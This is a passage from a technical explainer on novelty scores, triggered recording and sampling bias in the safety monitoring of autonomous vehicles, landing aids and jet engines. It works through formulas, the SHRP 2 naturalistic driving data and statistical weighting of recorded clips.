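No trigger fired on the horse-drawn cart that both models labelled as a parked van. A novelty score could flag such a scene without a rule about carts. The car computes an embedding of the scene, measures its distance from the embeddings of familiar scenes, and saves the recording if the distance exceeds a threshold. These detectors find unfamiliar conditions in tests. On the road, however, a particular kind of unfamiliar scene may be so rare that even an accurate detector raises far more false alarms than correct ones. Many unfamiliar scenes also have no effect on safety.

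### Distances and likelihoods

One common score is the squared Mahalanobis distance. It allows for how much each number in the embedding normally varies, and for which numbers tend to rise and fall together:

score = (z − μ)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (z − μ)

- z is the embedding of the new scene, written as a column of numbers.
- μ is the average embedding of the familiar scenes.
- Σ is the covariance matrix, a square table of how much each number varies and how each pair varies together. Σ<sup>−1</sup> is its inverse.
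- T turns a column into a row, so that the multiplication gives a single number.

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, the brightness of the sky and the brightness of the road, each measured in standard deviations from its average. On familiar roads they tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. A scene in which both are two standard deviations brighter than average has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 4.2. A scene in which the sky is two standard deviations darker than average and the road two brighter, as with fresh snow under heavy cloud, has one of 80. The two scenes are equally far from average in ordinary distance. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, few of which have such a simple meaning.

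Ranjbar, Hornauer and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Monitoring of Neural Networks Using Unsupervised Feature Learning and Novelty Estimation*, used a likelihood instead. They scaled every embedding to length 1, so that each image became a point on a sphere, and fitted a von Mises-Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve on a sphere:

φ(v) = C × exp(κ m<sup>T</sup>v)

C = κ<sup>d/2 − 1</sup> ÷ [(2π)<sup>d/2</sup> × I<sub>d/2 − 1</sub>(κ)]

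novelty = −ln φ(v)

- φ(v) is the likelihood of the new image under the distribution, and v is its embedding.
- d is how many numbers the embedding contains, 128 in this study.
- m is the average direction of the training embeddings, also of length 1. The product m<sup>T</sup>v is the cosine of the angle between v and m, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
- κ is the concentration. It is large if the training embeddings lie close together.
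- I is the modified Bessel function of the first kind, a standard mathematical function. It gives C the value that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Once engineers have fitted the distribution, C and κ stay constant, so the ranking of new images depends only on their angle from the average direction.

Both formulas compare a scene with a single average, so they can miss strange scenes if the familiar ones form separate groups. If the training data contain city streets by day and motorways by night, the average lies somewhere between them, where there may be no familiar scenes. A strange scene near that average gets a low score. Engineers can fit several distributions instead of one, or measure the distance to the nearest stored examples. A million stored embeddings of one kilobyte each would take up a gigabyte, and searching them takes time.

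### How well the likelihood method separated rain from sunshine

Nobody can label unfamiliar images in advance, so Ranjbar and colleagues trained their embedding network to recognise each training image as its own class. Images that look alike end up close together in the embedding. The team trained the network on 12,454 images of American roads in clear daylight, then tested whether the score separated new daylight images from images of rain, dusk and night.

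They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen novel image scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing would give 50%. For comparison, they used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, on the theory that it will reconstruct unfamiliar images badly.

| Novel condition | Von Mises-Fisher score | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 75.7% | 61.2% |
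| Dusk or dawn | 69.0% | 64.0% |
| Night | 80.4% | 78.0% |
| All three together | 78.3% | 75.0% |

These results are modest, given that a light sensor or a wiper switch could detect the same differences. The shortfall is partly due to the labels, since some images labelled as rainy look dry and a few labels are plainly wrong. In a harder test, the researchers removed all pedestrians from the training images and treated images with pedestrians as novel. The AUROC was 72.6%, and rose to 79.2% when they added consecutive images and the driver's actions.

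### Scores from the monitored model itself

A model's uncertainty is easier to record, but it does not measure whether conditions are novel. *Towards Explainable, Safe Autonomous Driving with Language Embeddings for Novelty Identification* (2024) distinguishes informative examples, about which a model is most uncertain, from novel ones, which differ from the labelled data. The landing aid reported little uncertainty on the two-tone runway, even though the runway was novel.

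The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes a case much like the cart. A model that learned the object classes of a standard driving data set has no class for dogs, so when a dog crosses the road, the model cannot identify it correctly and may give a wrong answer with high confidence.

Engineers can also examine a model's internal computations. Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* for a network that, like the landing aid's, finds the corners of a runway. The network divides an image into 256 patches and computes 384 numbers for each. The researchers decomposed these numbers into 512 recurring patterns, with only a few present in each patch. They classed a pattern as content, such as runway edges, if it behaved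 the same way in images from two simulators and two satellite sources, and otherwise as style, such as haze or colour.

Valentin and colleagues designed their monitor for images that lie within the ODD and on which models agree, but in which the network fails to find the runway's features. The monitor checks whether enough of the useful patterns are present and rejects the prediction if not. It uses 34 of the 512 patterns, about three quarters of which are content patterns, and reached an AUROC of 0.96 on an artificial data set derived from their runway images.

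The two-tone runway may be harder to recognise. Its seam looks like a runway threshold, so the image could contain all the usual patterns with one in the wrong place. Small misplacements matter because an error of more than two pixels can shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres.

A monitor can also learn from past errors. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) trains small networks to predict, from a driving model's internal numbers, whether its planned path will lead to a collision or stray too far from the recorded path. Such a monitor predicts mistakes directly, but it needs examples to learn from and may not recognise kinds of mistake missing from them.

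### Recording only objects that differ from earlier ones

Reis, Ransiek and colleagues (2025), in *A Data-Driven Novelty Score for Diverse In-Vehicle Data Recording*, score individual objects and update the definition of "familiar" as the vehicle records:

1. The system crops each object of interest from the image and resizes it to 64 by 64 pixels.
2. A pretrained image network turns the crop into 2,560 numbers.
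3. The system computes the Mahalanobis score, using the average and covariance of the objects recorded so far.
4. If the score exceeds the threshold, the system records the image and adds the object to the average and covariance. Otherwise it discards the image.

The car does not need to keep old embeddings for this. After N recorded objects, a new one with embedding z changes the average to:

new average = (N × old average + z) ÷ (N + 1)

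A similar formula updates the covariance matrix. At four bytes per entry, the matrix uses about 26 megabytes however long the car drives. Early on, there are too few objects for the matrix to have an inverse, so Reis and colleagues blend it with a simpler matrix that has one.

On a desktop computer with a graphics card, the system processed 32 images a second even with 64 new objects in each. Larger crops are impractical because one update of the covariance took more than eight seconds at 256 by 256 pixels.

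Reis and colleagues tested the system on 8,164 photographs of German traffic signs. To imitate repetitive driving, they also built streams containing 2, 4, 8 or 16 copies of the collection in random order, and tried five thresholds on each stream. They compared the selected images with a random selection of the same size and with the full stream, but not with another novelty detector's selection. In one example stream, the system kept the first 78 images. By image 8,743 it was discarding more than it kept, and from image 52,984 it discarded everything.

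They then trained a small sign classifier on each selection. With no added copies, discarding 10% of the images raised its accuracy on the test set from 42% to 44%. With eight copies, accuracy held steady or improved even after the system had discarded more than 90% of the images. Random selections did as well in some settings, but their accuracy was lower on average and varied more. Discarding too many images made accuracy fall sharply.

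Most of the 90% reduction comes from the copying. In a stream with eight copies of every image, seven out of eight images are redundant by design. Discarding 90% of the stream leaves a set 80% as large as the original collection, the size that Reis and colleagues found best at every level of repetition. The saving beyond the artificial copies is therefore about a fifth of the original collection.

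The selection did make the data more balanced. With four copies and the highest threshold, the most common sign was 5.9 times as frequent as the rarest, down from 13.3 times in the full stream, but only about 170 images remained. An accuracy of 44% is far below what good classifiers achieve on these signs, so a gain of two percentage points is weak evidence about the detector in a modern car. The researchers did not test the score on objects labelled as novel, so its recall and false-alarm rate are unknown.

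### A threshold that drifts

Real driving is less repetitive than copied photographs. In a master's thesis, *Novelty-Aware Frame Selection for Streaming Object Detection*, Lindberg (2026) tested a Mahalanobis score on images of real driving. The reference set was 2,000 images of daytime city driving, 20% of which scored above the threshold. Lindberg then scored about 88,000 other images from European roads.

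With the reference and threshold fixed, the filter accepted 77% of the images. At twilight and at night it accepted nearly every image, so it could no longer separate unusual night scenes from normal ones. To fix this, Lindberg recomputed the embeddings, reference and threshold after every 1,600 accepted images, using the original city scenes and recently accepted ones. This reduced acceptance to between 21% and 27% in the main versions.

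Regular updating makes the score relative to recent driving. The new threshold always lets through a share of familiar scenes, even when the driving has been uneventful. Updating can also add a hazard to the reference before anyone has examined it, which makes a slow shift across a fleet hard to detect from one car.

Training on the selected images gave only modestly better detection than training on an equal volume of random ones. Lindberg considers better coverage of unfamiliar conditions the main practical benefit. A 20% acceptance rate is about 300 times what the example car's upload allowance permits, so the car would need a much higher threshold.

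### Telling a new condition from a fault in a jet engine

An aircraft engine's sensors produce more than a gigabyte an hour, and the aircraft can send only about a thousandth of that to the ground. A group from the University of Sheffield and Rolls-Royce built a monitor that chooses what to send. *In-flight Novelty Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) introduced the monitor, and *Distributed digital twins for health monitoring* (Hartwell, Montana and colleagues, 2024) describes it more fully.

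Several small neural networks each predict one measurement, such as the pressure behind the compressor, from other measurements. Each network also predicts how large its error is likely to be. The score is:

score = (y − μ)<sup>2</sup> ÷ σ<sup>2</sup>

Here y is the measured value, μ the predicted value and σ the predicted standard deviation of the error. The score is the Mahalanobis formula applied to a single measurement. Suppose the pressure is 10 psi above the prediction. If σ is 1 psi, the score is 100 and the engine is probably behaving strangely. If σ is 5 psi, because the aircraft is flying higher than any flight in the training data, the score is only 4.

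The monitor keeps two ranked lists, one for high scores and one for high σ. Hartwell and colleagues use "novelty" for the scores, which often indicate faults. Conditions that are novel in the sense used for cars and runways mostly appear on the high-σ list. Engineers on the ground can check the data on that list for faults and use the data to retrain the networks, after which similar flights no longer fill the list.

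One test used recordings from 116 airline flights, with the first 60 used to train the networks. The monitor detected a known fault on flight 113. It also found the same pattern three and six flights earlier, which the existing monitoring had missed. Flight 111 also scored high because of odd shaft-speed readings, and the researchers could not tell whether these came from a fault or were harmless.

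A second test used simulated engines wearing out under six operating conditions. The score rose with wear in five of them. In the sixth, the networks predicted badly and σ was large, so the score stayed low even as the engines wore. The list for high σ would still have saved those data, which is a good reason to keep both lists.

The method depends on σ growing when conditions are unfamiliar. In the airline data, σ grew where training examples were sparse. But the networks learn σ from familiar flights, and nothing forces it to be large on unfamiliar ones.

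The paper's abstract describes the monitor as deployed on Rolls-Royce Pearl 15 engines, but its conclusion refers to an upcoming flight-test programme. The published results come from the airline recordings and the simulation, so they support the method but don't show how it performed in the flight trials.

### A thousand false alarms for each real find

A detector can look excellent in a test and still be nearly useless on the road if the condition is rare enough. Suppose one clip in 100,000 is novel, and a detector has a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Its precision is:

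precision = (r × p) ÷ [r × p + f × (1 − p)]

where r is the recall, p the share of clips that are novel and f the false-alarm rate. Among 100,000 clips, the detector catches 0.95 novel ones on average and wrongly flags 1,000. It therefore flags about 1,050 clips for each real one it finds, a precision of less than 0.1%.

Raising the recall to 100% would hardly help, because the false alarms come from the 99,999 ordinary clips. To reach 10% precision at the same recall, the false-alarm rate must fall to about 0.009%, or fewer than one ordinary clip in 11,000.

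A car that drives 30 hours a month produces 5,400 clips of 20 seconds each. A false-alarm rate of 1% would flag 54 of them, but the upload allowance has room for only three. At a rate of 0.009%, each car would send a false alarm about once every two months. A million cars would flag roughly half a million clips a month, and one in ten of those would be novel.

A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most novel scenes when few false alarms are allowed. If the scores of ordinary and novel scenes follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.96 means that a threshold with a false-alarm rate of 0.009% catches about 10% of novel scenes. At an AUROC of 0.80, roughly what Ranjbar and colleagues measured for night, a threshold with the same false-alarm rate catches about 0.6%. Real scores may have a different shape, so developers should measure recall at the false-alarm rate they can tolerate.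 Measuring such a low rate takes a lot of ordinary data, but in the night test, novel images outnumbered ordinary ones by more than two to one.

The landing aid's manufacturer could use a much worse detector. Its 200 aircraft make 73,000 approaches a year, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per approach would produce two flags a day. One person could review them all, even though a year might pass without any of them revealing a new condition.

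### Scenes that look new and scenes that defeat the model

Some novel clips may not be worth finding, although the calculation so far has counted them all as if they were. A street decorated for a festival may be unlike anything in the training data and still cause no error in the car's estimates of lanes, vehicles and pedestrians. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, 2025) objects to novelty detectors in general on the grounds that an unfamiliar input need not lead to a breach of safety.

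Ranjbar and colleagues checked whether novelty was related to error by training a second network to label every pixel of a road scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. Its errors generally grew as the novelty score rose, but with considerable scatter, so the score is a rough guide to error and a poor substitute for measuring it.

The opposite failure is more dangerous. In the roadworks, the ground-off strip covers a small part of an otherwise ordinary motorway image. An embedding of the whole image may hardly change, so the score stays low while the car follows the wrong line. The detector could miss the two-tone runway in the same way if the embedding mainly reflects the countryside, the sky and a long pale strip in the middle.

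Scoring each object separately would help with the cart. The detector would crop it as a van, and its embedding might lie far from those of other vans. But this works only if the detector finds something to crop. A ground-off strip is not an object, so it gets no score, and neither does an obstacle that the detector misses.

Models also make mistakes on familiar kinds of scenes, and measures of novelty are not designed to find these mistakes. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that developers should judge a monitor by how well it detects wrong predictions, because familiarity does not reliably indicate whether data are safe.

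How reliable a detector must be also depends on its purpose. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with vision-based landing, describes the usual task as detecting and rejecting unfamiliar inputs. During an approach, a false alarm would take guidance away from the pilot. In a recorder, it only wastes storage and a reviewer's time, so a score too unreliable to control the display may still be good enough to choose which clips to keep.

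### Combining novelty with other evidence

The usual remedy for both failures is to combine the novelty score with disagreement triggers and measured errors. Requiring two signals before recording reduces false alarms but lowers recall. If two detectors each have a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and their mistakes are independent, requiring both gives a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. Precision rises from under 0.1% to about 8%. Recording when either signal fires would raise recall to almost 99.8% but double the false alarms.

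Recording only when the novelty score and the disagreement with satellite positioning are both high would have missed the landing on the two-tone runway if its novelty score was low, even though the disagreement was 300 metres. An error that large should be recorded whatever the scene looks like. Novelty is more useful for choosing among weaker signals, such as a brief disagreement between two models, and for scenes with no independent reference.

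Lin goes further and proposes a monitor that doesn't use novelty to decide. It predicts where the vehicle will go, checks whether that path would break a safety rule, and adjusts its margin of error as conditions change. In two case studies with racing cars, it had high recall and gave timely warnings but lost some precision. A recorder built on it would save near misses and leave out festival decorations. It would also leave out the cart, because the car passed it with plenty of room.

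A vision-language model, which can describe images in words, could also catch the cart. It is trained on a far wider range of images than a driving model, so it may recognise a cart that is new to the car's detector. If it describes a cart where the detector reports a van, the car could flag the disagreement between the two models, which were trained on different data.

Some of this work already happens away from the car. *Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection* (2025) uses a vision-language model to pick training scenes that contain rare objects. It reports that, with 20% of the training data, these scenes led to better detection of those objects than randomly selected ones. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) uses a language model to extract the elements of a scene from written descriptions, and scores each element by how rarely it occurs. People then checked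 the ranking and chose 1,000 scenes.

In *Risk-Adaptive Edge-Cloud Visual Reasoning for Communication-Efficient Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) put a small vision-language model in the car. This model and a light object detector together determine when to query a larger model in a data centre. In a driving simulator, the system completed as many tasks as one that sent queries at regular intervals, with 54.1% fewer queries. When roadworks appeared partway through a drive, it sent a query before the next scheduled one would have gone out. However, lane changes took longer. Deciding when to query is much like deciding when to record, but the experiment did not measure how many unfamiliar scenes the small model missed.

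The clearest evidence that novelty scores can improve other monitors comes from chatbots. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested guard models, which check a language model's inputs and answers for unsafe behaviour, on kinds of failure missing from their training data. A small guard model combined with a novelty detector outperformed a guard model 20 times its size. The evidence for vehicles is weaker. Smart Black Box 2.0 combined prediction errors with an accident detector but barely separated anomalies from normal driving.

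Like the engine monitor, a car could keep separate ranked lists instead of merging the signals into one number. It could reserve one of its three monthly clips for the highest novelty score and another for the largest disagreement. The first snowfall of the winter would then fill only the novelty list, leaving room for a clip of a lane marking that the car misread on an ordinary-looking road.

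## What do triggered recordings leave out?

The example car's three clips a month are a poor sample of its driving, however it divides them among its triggers, because they include hardly any ordinary driving and leave out every failure that set off no trigger. Engineers can use them to prove that a kind of failure happens, but not to tell how often. Statisticians call the error that comes from relying on such a sample selection bias.

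Triggered clips need to be compared with recordings of ordinary driving, because a feature can be common in the clips simply because it is common on the road. *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* (Hankey, Perez and McClafferty, 2016) gives the example of checking the mirrors. Drivers do this so often that it will appear in many recordings of crashes, and someone who saw only those recordings might conclude that it was dangerous.

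Suppose 30% of the clips of misread lane markings show low sun, and the triggers work equally well in all light. If the fleet does 5% of its driving in low sun, the error is six times as common there as on average, but if it does 30%, the error is no more common there than on average. The triggered clips would be the same in both cases, because they don't show how much of the fleet's driving is in low sun. *A Review of Data Analytic Applications in Road Traffic Safety. Part 1* makes the same point about crash research, which also has to study the conditions in which crashes do not occur.

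### What drops out between the road and the reviewer

Some owners never agree to share data, and an owner's agreement doesn't cover everyone who borrows the car. The SHRP 2 study, described by Hankey and colleagues, recorded the everyday driving of about 3,400 volunteers at six sites in the United States between 2010 and 2013. Its staff checked who was driving on nearly every trip and discarded more than 10% of trips because the driver had probably not agreed to take part. All but nine of the 3,358 vehicles had at least one such trip.

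The volunteers were also unrepresentative of drivers in general. *Longitudinal Research on Aging Drivers (LongROAD)* notes that SHRP 2 recruited a disproportionate number of older people. Researchers can correct for age because they know it, but they can't correct for unmeasured differences, such as how carefully volunteers drive compared with other drivers.

A car must also be able to send its data. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (NHTSA, 2024) describes the US road safety regulator's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system. It reports that Tesla receives crash data only if the car has a mobile connection and its antenna survives. Tesla mostly receives data for crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and only 18% of crashes reported to the police set off an airbag.

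In a June 2026 letter released by Senator Markey's office (2026), two US senators called Tesla's data a "self-selected dataset" that may miss some of the worst crashes. They added that manufacturers do not have to tell NHTSA how far their vehicles drove, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the compulsory reports. The letter is political advocacy, but NHTSA had already found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's data link missed.

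Recordings also cover only the roads the fleet drives. More than 60% of SHRP 2's data came from around Seattle, Tampa and Buffalo, so it is of limited use for studying desert roads.

*Smartphone-based Hard-braking Event Detection at Scale for Road Safety Services* (2022) tested whether connected vehicles resemble other vehicles. It trained a detector on phones linked to a car's own system, then used it on phones without a link, which greatly increased the number of roads covered. Across road segments in five regions, the two groups' hard-braking rates had a correlation above 0.5, which the paper interpreted as no meaningful bias. The correlation is some evidence that both groups brake hard on the same roads, but it would be just as high if one group braked hard twice as often everywhere, so it does not show that the rates are equal.

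Many triggers favour failures that somebody noticed in time to react. Knipling, in *Naturalistic Driving Events*, criticises driving studies for relying on events that are mostly evasive manoeuvres. In the American 100-car study, which supplied the braking limits for some recent triggers, drivers reacted in 95% of near-crashes but only 66% of crashes. The gap was wider for lorries, whose drivers made no attempt to avoid a collision in 1.5% of triggered events, compared with 44% of crashes that killed or injured someone. Automated systems also do not brake for hazards they have not detected.

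A saved clip can still get lost. If the car uses up its monthly data allowance by the tenth, later clips have to wait or replace earlier ones. A recorder that ranks clips by value, like the one Feng and colleagues built, deliberately changes the mix of clips it keeps, so the share of anomalies in its memory differs from their share on the road.

Finally, reviewers cannot look at everything. SHRP 2's reviewers started with the most violent movements and looked at parts of about 6.7% of the trips. Hankey and colleagues expect most of the crashes the reviewers missed to be minor, but warn that some missed near-crashes may be severe.

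### Weighting each clip by its chance of being recorded

Selective recording does much less harm if engineers know each clip's inclusion probability, the chance that the car would record it. Suppose the cars record every clip that sets off a trigger, plus a random one in 10,000 of the rest. Each failure in the randomly chosen clips then represents about 10,000 failures, nearly all of them unrecorded.

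The statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the general formula in 1952. Each recorded failure counts as one divided by its inclusion probability:

estimated failures = sum over all clips of (I<sub>i</sub> × y<sub>i</sub> ÷ π<sub>i</sub>)

- y<sub>i</sub> is 1 if clip i shows a failure and 0 if it does not. The true number of failures is the sum of all the y<sub>i</sub>.
- I<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the car records clip i and 0 if it does not, so unrecorded clips add nothing to the estimate.
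- π<sub>i</sub> is the inclusion probability of clip i.

If the cars repeated the random draw many times, the average of I<sub>i</sub> would be π<sub>i</sub>. The average of each term would be π<sub>i</sub> × y<sub>i</sub> ÷ π<sub>i</sub>, which is y<sub>i</sub>, so the average of the whole estimate would be the true number of failures. This works only if every clip has some chance of being recorded, because no recorded clip can represent a kind of driving for which π<sub>i</sub> is zero.

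Take a fleet of 20,000 example cars. Each produces 5,400 clips of 20 seconds a month, so the fleet produces 108 million.

| | Clips that set off a trigger | All other clips |
|---|---|---|
| Clips in the month | 50,000 | About 108 million |
| Share recorded | All | 1 in 10,000 |
| Clips reviewed | 50,000 | About 10,800 |
| Failures found | 300 | 4 |
| Weight of each failure | 1 | 10,000 |
| Estimated failures | 300 | 40,000 |

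The estimate is 40,300 failures, or one in about 2,700 clips, and the triggers caught only 0.7% of them. Without the random sample, the company could have overestimated or underestimated the failure rate. The rate among triggered clips, 0.6%, is 16 times the rate across all clips, while dividing the 300 known failures by all 108 million clips gives a rate more than 130 times too low.

The estimate is rough because it rests on only four failures. If samples like this one contained 1.09 failures on average, four or more would turn up 2.5% of the time, and if they contained 10.24, four or fewer would turn up 2.5% of the time. Multiplying these averages by 10,000 gives a 95% interval of about 11,000 to 102,000 missed failures. Even at the lower end, the triggers caught less than 3% of all failures.

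The random draw must not depend on what the cameras record. A car's computer can pick a random number between 0 and 1 for each 20-second period, and save the recording if the number is below 0.0001. The company then has to track what happens to each clip. If poor reception blocks half of the random clips from rural roads, their real inclusion probability is one in 20,000, and weighting each clip by 10,000 will count only half of the rural failures. A reviewer who overlooks half of the failures causes the same undercount. The estimate also covers only participating cars, because a car whose owner refuses has an inclusion probability of zero.

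### How SHRP 2 sampled ordinary driving

SHRP 2's cars recorded whole trips, so researchers could run triggers afterwards and search the recordings for anything the triggers had missed. The Transportation Research Board's *What is the SHRP 2 Safety Data?* puts the total at about 35 million miles and more than a million hours of video.

Hankey and colleagues ran a dozen triggers on 5,512,900 trip files. They identified 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes from the triggers, drivers' reports and events that reviewers found by chance. The best trigger flagged braking of at least 0.65 g, and 22% of the moments it flagged were crashes, near-crashes or milder conflicts. The rate was 8% or less for the other automatic triggers and 15% for a button that drivers could press, although some of the button events involved only other vehicles. Hankey and colleagues point out that the button may be the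 only way to find some near-crashes, such as when another car almost hits the side of the driver's own.

The comparison set contains 20,000 random clips of ordinary driving, called baselines. Each driver's share depended on how long they had driven above 5 mph, and every driver supplied at least one clip. Another 12,586 clips remain from an early round of sampling, before all the data had arrived. They make the sample larger but do not represent the drivers in proportion.

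The researchers considered matching each crash with ordinary driving in similar conditions, such as the same time of day and weather. Matching can answer a narrow question more precisely, but it cannot show how common a condition is, because the researchers choose the conditions. They therefore preferred a random sample. Reviewers noted the light, weather, road surface and any roadworks in each baseline, so other researchers can compare how often these occur in crashes and in ordinary driving.

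The baselines last about 20 seconds each and total 111 hours, so SHRP 2 sampled roughly one hour in 9,000. This was enough to estimate that drivers were talking on a hand-held phone in 3.2% of ordinary driving, with a margin of error of about a quarter of a percentage point. A condition that occurs once in 100,000 hours would almost certainly not appear in the sample.

A good random sample does not prevent a bad comparison. In 2016, Dingus and colleagues used SHRP 2 to estimate the risk of talking on a hand-held phone, with this odds ratio:

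odds ratio = (crashes while talking ÷ crashes with no distracting activity) ÷ (baselines while talking ÷ baselines with no distracting activity)

The resulting ratio was 2.2, which suggests that talking roughly doubles the risk. Young (2017), in *Talking on a Wireless Cellular Device While Driving*, repeated the calculation and found that the groups were not comparable. Many of the talking drivers were also doing something else, such as adjusting a control, while the comparison drivers were only driving. Clips with driving errors such as speeding also raised the ratio. When Young corrected for both problems, the ratio fell below 1.

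The second correction is debatable. If talking makes a driver miss a stop sign, removing clips with driving errors also excludes some of the harm talking causes from the data. But a car company could easily create a problem like the first if its reviewers searched every failure clip for low sun and only glanced at the random clips.

Knipling also objects that studies of this type rely on near-crashes, which may be a poor guide to crashes. In the 100-car study, the two had almost the same mix of weather conditions, but 54% of crashes involved a single vehicle, compared with 8% of near-crashes. Nearly two thirds of SHRP 2's events are near-crashes. Knipling suggests giving more weight to the under-represented types until the events resemble real crashes. This could help with single-vehicle events, which are rare in the data, but not with kinds of crash that the triggers never detect.

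### Estimating the missed failures from two triggers

A company without random clips might try to work out how many failures it has missed from the overlap between two triggers. Ecologists use this method, capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some, mark them and let them go, then catch a second group and see what share of it is marked. For triggers, the formula is:

estimated total = (failures caught by A × failures caught by B) ÷ failures caught by both

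Suppose a braking trigger caught 200 of the 300 known failures, a disagreement trigger caught 150, and 50 set off both. The braking trigger caught a third of the failures that the disagreement trigger found. If it also caught a third of all failures, there are 600 in total.

The random sample gave an estimate of 40,300, and both figures can come from the same fleet. Suppose 600 of the failures are sudden swerves or stops. The braking trigger catches a third of these and the disagreement trigger catches a quarter, independently of each other, so they catch 200 and 150 failures, including 50 that both catch. The other 39,700 failures are slow drifts, like the one in the roadworks, which neither trigger can detect. Capture-recapture estimates the number of sudden failures correctly but leaves out all the drifts.

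The estimate can also be wrong for detectable failures. A violent event often sets off several triggers, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate smaller. In SHRP 2, hard braking could set off both the braking trigger and the anti-lock brake trigger. The automatic triggers correctly flagged near-crashes more than 7,000 times, although there were only 2,705 near-crashes. If two triggers mostly detect different failures, the overlap is small and the estimate may be too high.

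Capture-recapture is therefore more useful for showing that triggers miss many failures than for showing that they catch most of them. If two triggers meant to catch the same failures hardly overlap in what they record, both are missing a lot. A large overlap may only mean that both miss the same kinds of failure.

### How retraining changes the next recordings

Engineers retrain the model on the clips they receive, and the new model changes what the cars record next. If the company retrains on its 300 triggered failures, which include no slow drifts, the model improves only on sudden failures.

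| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden failures | 600 | 60 |
| Slow drifts | 39,700 | 39,700 |
| All failures | 40,300 | 39,760 |
| Failures the triggers record | 300 | 30 |

The triggered clips suggest a tenfold improvement, but the number of failures has fallen by only 1.3%. The next training set will again contain no drifts, so repeating the process won't correct the problem. A random sample would show that something was wrong. If failures had fallen tenfold, the sample would contain 0.4 failures on average, so finding four again would be very unlikely.

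Retraining can also weaken the triggers. If the driving model and the shadow model learn from the same clips, they may make more of the same mistakes, and the disagreement trigger then fires less often. Reis and colleagues point out that a learned anomaly detector's definition of normal stays fixed until engineers retrain it. If the new training data includes scenes of ground-off lane markings as ordinary driving, the detector will stop flagging them.

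Reis and colleagues propose a system that favours images that fill gaps in the data set. It should produce a balanced training set, as intended, but the mix of scenes in that set deliberately differs from the mix on the road. In their mathematical model, the vehicle keeps or discards each item according to its value alone. Scenes below the cut-off have no chance of being recorded, so weighting the recorded scenes cannot correct for their absence. Giving every scene a small random chance of being recorded would solve this.

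### How small the random share can be

Random recording is an inefficient way to collect training data. In the example, engineers found one failure in every 167 triggered clips but only one in every 2,700 random clips. Random clips also use scarce bandwidth, which Reis and colleagues would reserve for the data most useful for the task.

The random clips are worth recording because they let engineers measure what the triggers miss. Engineers also need examples of missed failures, such as these four, before they can write a trigger for slow drifts.

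Even in a fleet of 20,000, each car sends a random clip only about once every two months, which takes up a moderate 16% of its upload allowance. A larger fleet can use a much smaller share, because the precision of the estimate depends mainly on the number of failures in the sample. A million cars that each recorded one clip in 500,000 would supply the same 10,800 clips a month. Each car would send one about every eight years and use 0.3% of its allowance.

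At that point the reviewers' time is more likely to be the limit. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of failures found, from about 50% with four failures to about 10% with 100. At one failure in 2,700 clips, reviewers would have to go through 270,000 clips, or 1,500 hours of video, to find 100. The 60 hours in the example are enough for a company that only wants to know whether its triggers catch most failures or hardly any.

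The random share can vary by location. The cars could record one clip in 1,000 in mapped roadworks and one in 50,000 on familiar motorways, as long as the company logs which rate applied to each clip.

Uneven sampling would also suit the landing aid. Its manufacturer can keep compressed images from all 73,000 approaches a year, so it needs to sample only when choosing which ones to review. Reviewing a random one in 100 would mean checking two approaches a day. Suppose 20 approaches in a month go to the resurfaced runway and five of them produce large errors. The reviewers would have a 5% chance of seeing at least one of the five. If they checked one random approach from every airfield each month, the chance would rise to 25%, and an error found at this airfield would count as 20 because the reviewed approach represents all 20. Comparing every approach with satellite positioning would find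 all five errors, so the reviewers' time is better spent on failures that this comparison misses, such as a mower on the runway that the system did not report.

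## How are new hazardous conditions found in the recordings?

After reviewers find a failure in the clips, engineers need to work out which features of the scene caused it and where else those features occur. They can describe this task using ISO 21448, the road-safety standard on hazardous behaviour that occurs without a fault, which groups scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them.

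| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A freshly painted lane in daylight | Snow over the lane markings, which the manufacturer has excluded from the ODD |
| Unknown | A street decorated for a festival, which the car handles well | The ground-off markings in the roadworks, before anyone has investigated the drift |

The standard's aim is to make the risk from both hazardous groups acceptably low. Engineers can shrink the known hazardous group by improving the system or restricting its use. To shrink the unknown hazardous group, they must discover the scenarios in it. Each discovery moves a scenario into the known hazardous group, and a successful fix then moves it into the known non-hazardous group. Estimating how much remains undiscovered is a separate, statistical problem.

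An unknown scenario can be common and made up of familiar conditions. Drivers meet low sun and wet roads every winter, and the training data may contain plenty of both, but the developers may never have considered that low sun reflecting off a wet road can hide a lane marking. That combination is a triggering condition if it makes the car leave its lane. Investigators have to separate it from details of the scene that make no difference, such as the colour of the car ahead.

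### From one clip to a triggering condition

Suppose the car in the roadworks saved a clip of its drift towards the ground-off strip, an hour after rain had stopped. An engineer first replays the clip through the same software version, which again misclassifies the strip as the lane marking.

The driver ended the drift, so the engineer also has to estimate what would have happened otherwise, using a counterfactual replay. The strip is two degrees off the yellow line, so a car following the strip at 25 metres a second moves sideways at 0.87 metres a second. A 1.9-metre-wide car in a 3.25-metre lane has about 0.68 metres to spare on each side. The car stayed in its lane, but its behaviour was hazardous because it would have crossed the line in 0.8 seconds if the driver had not ended the drift.

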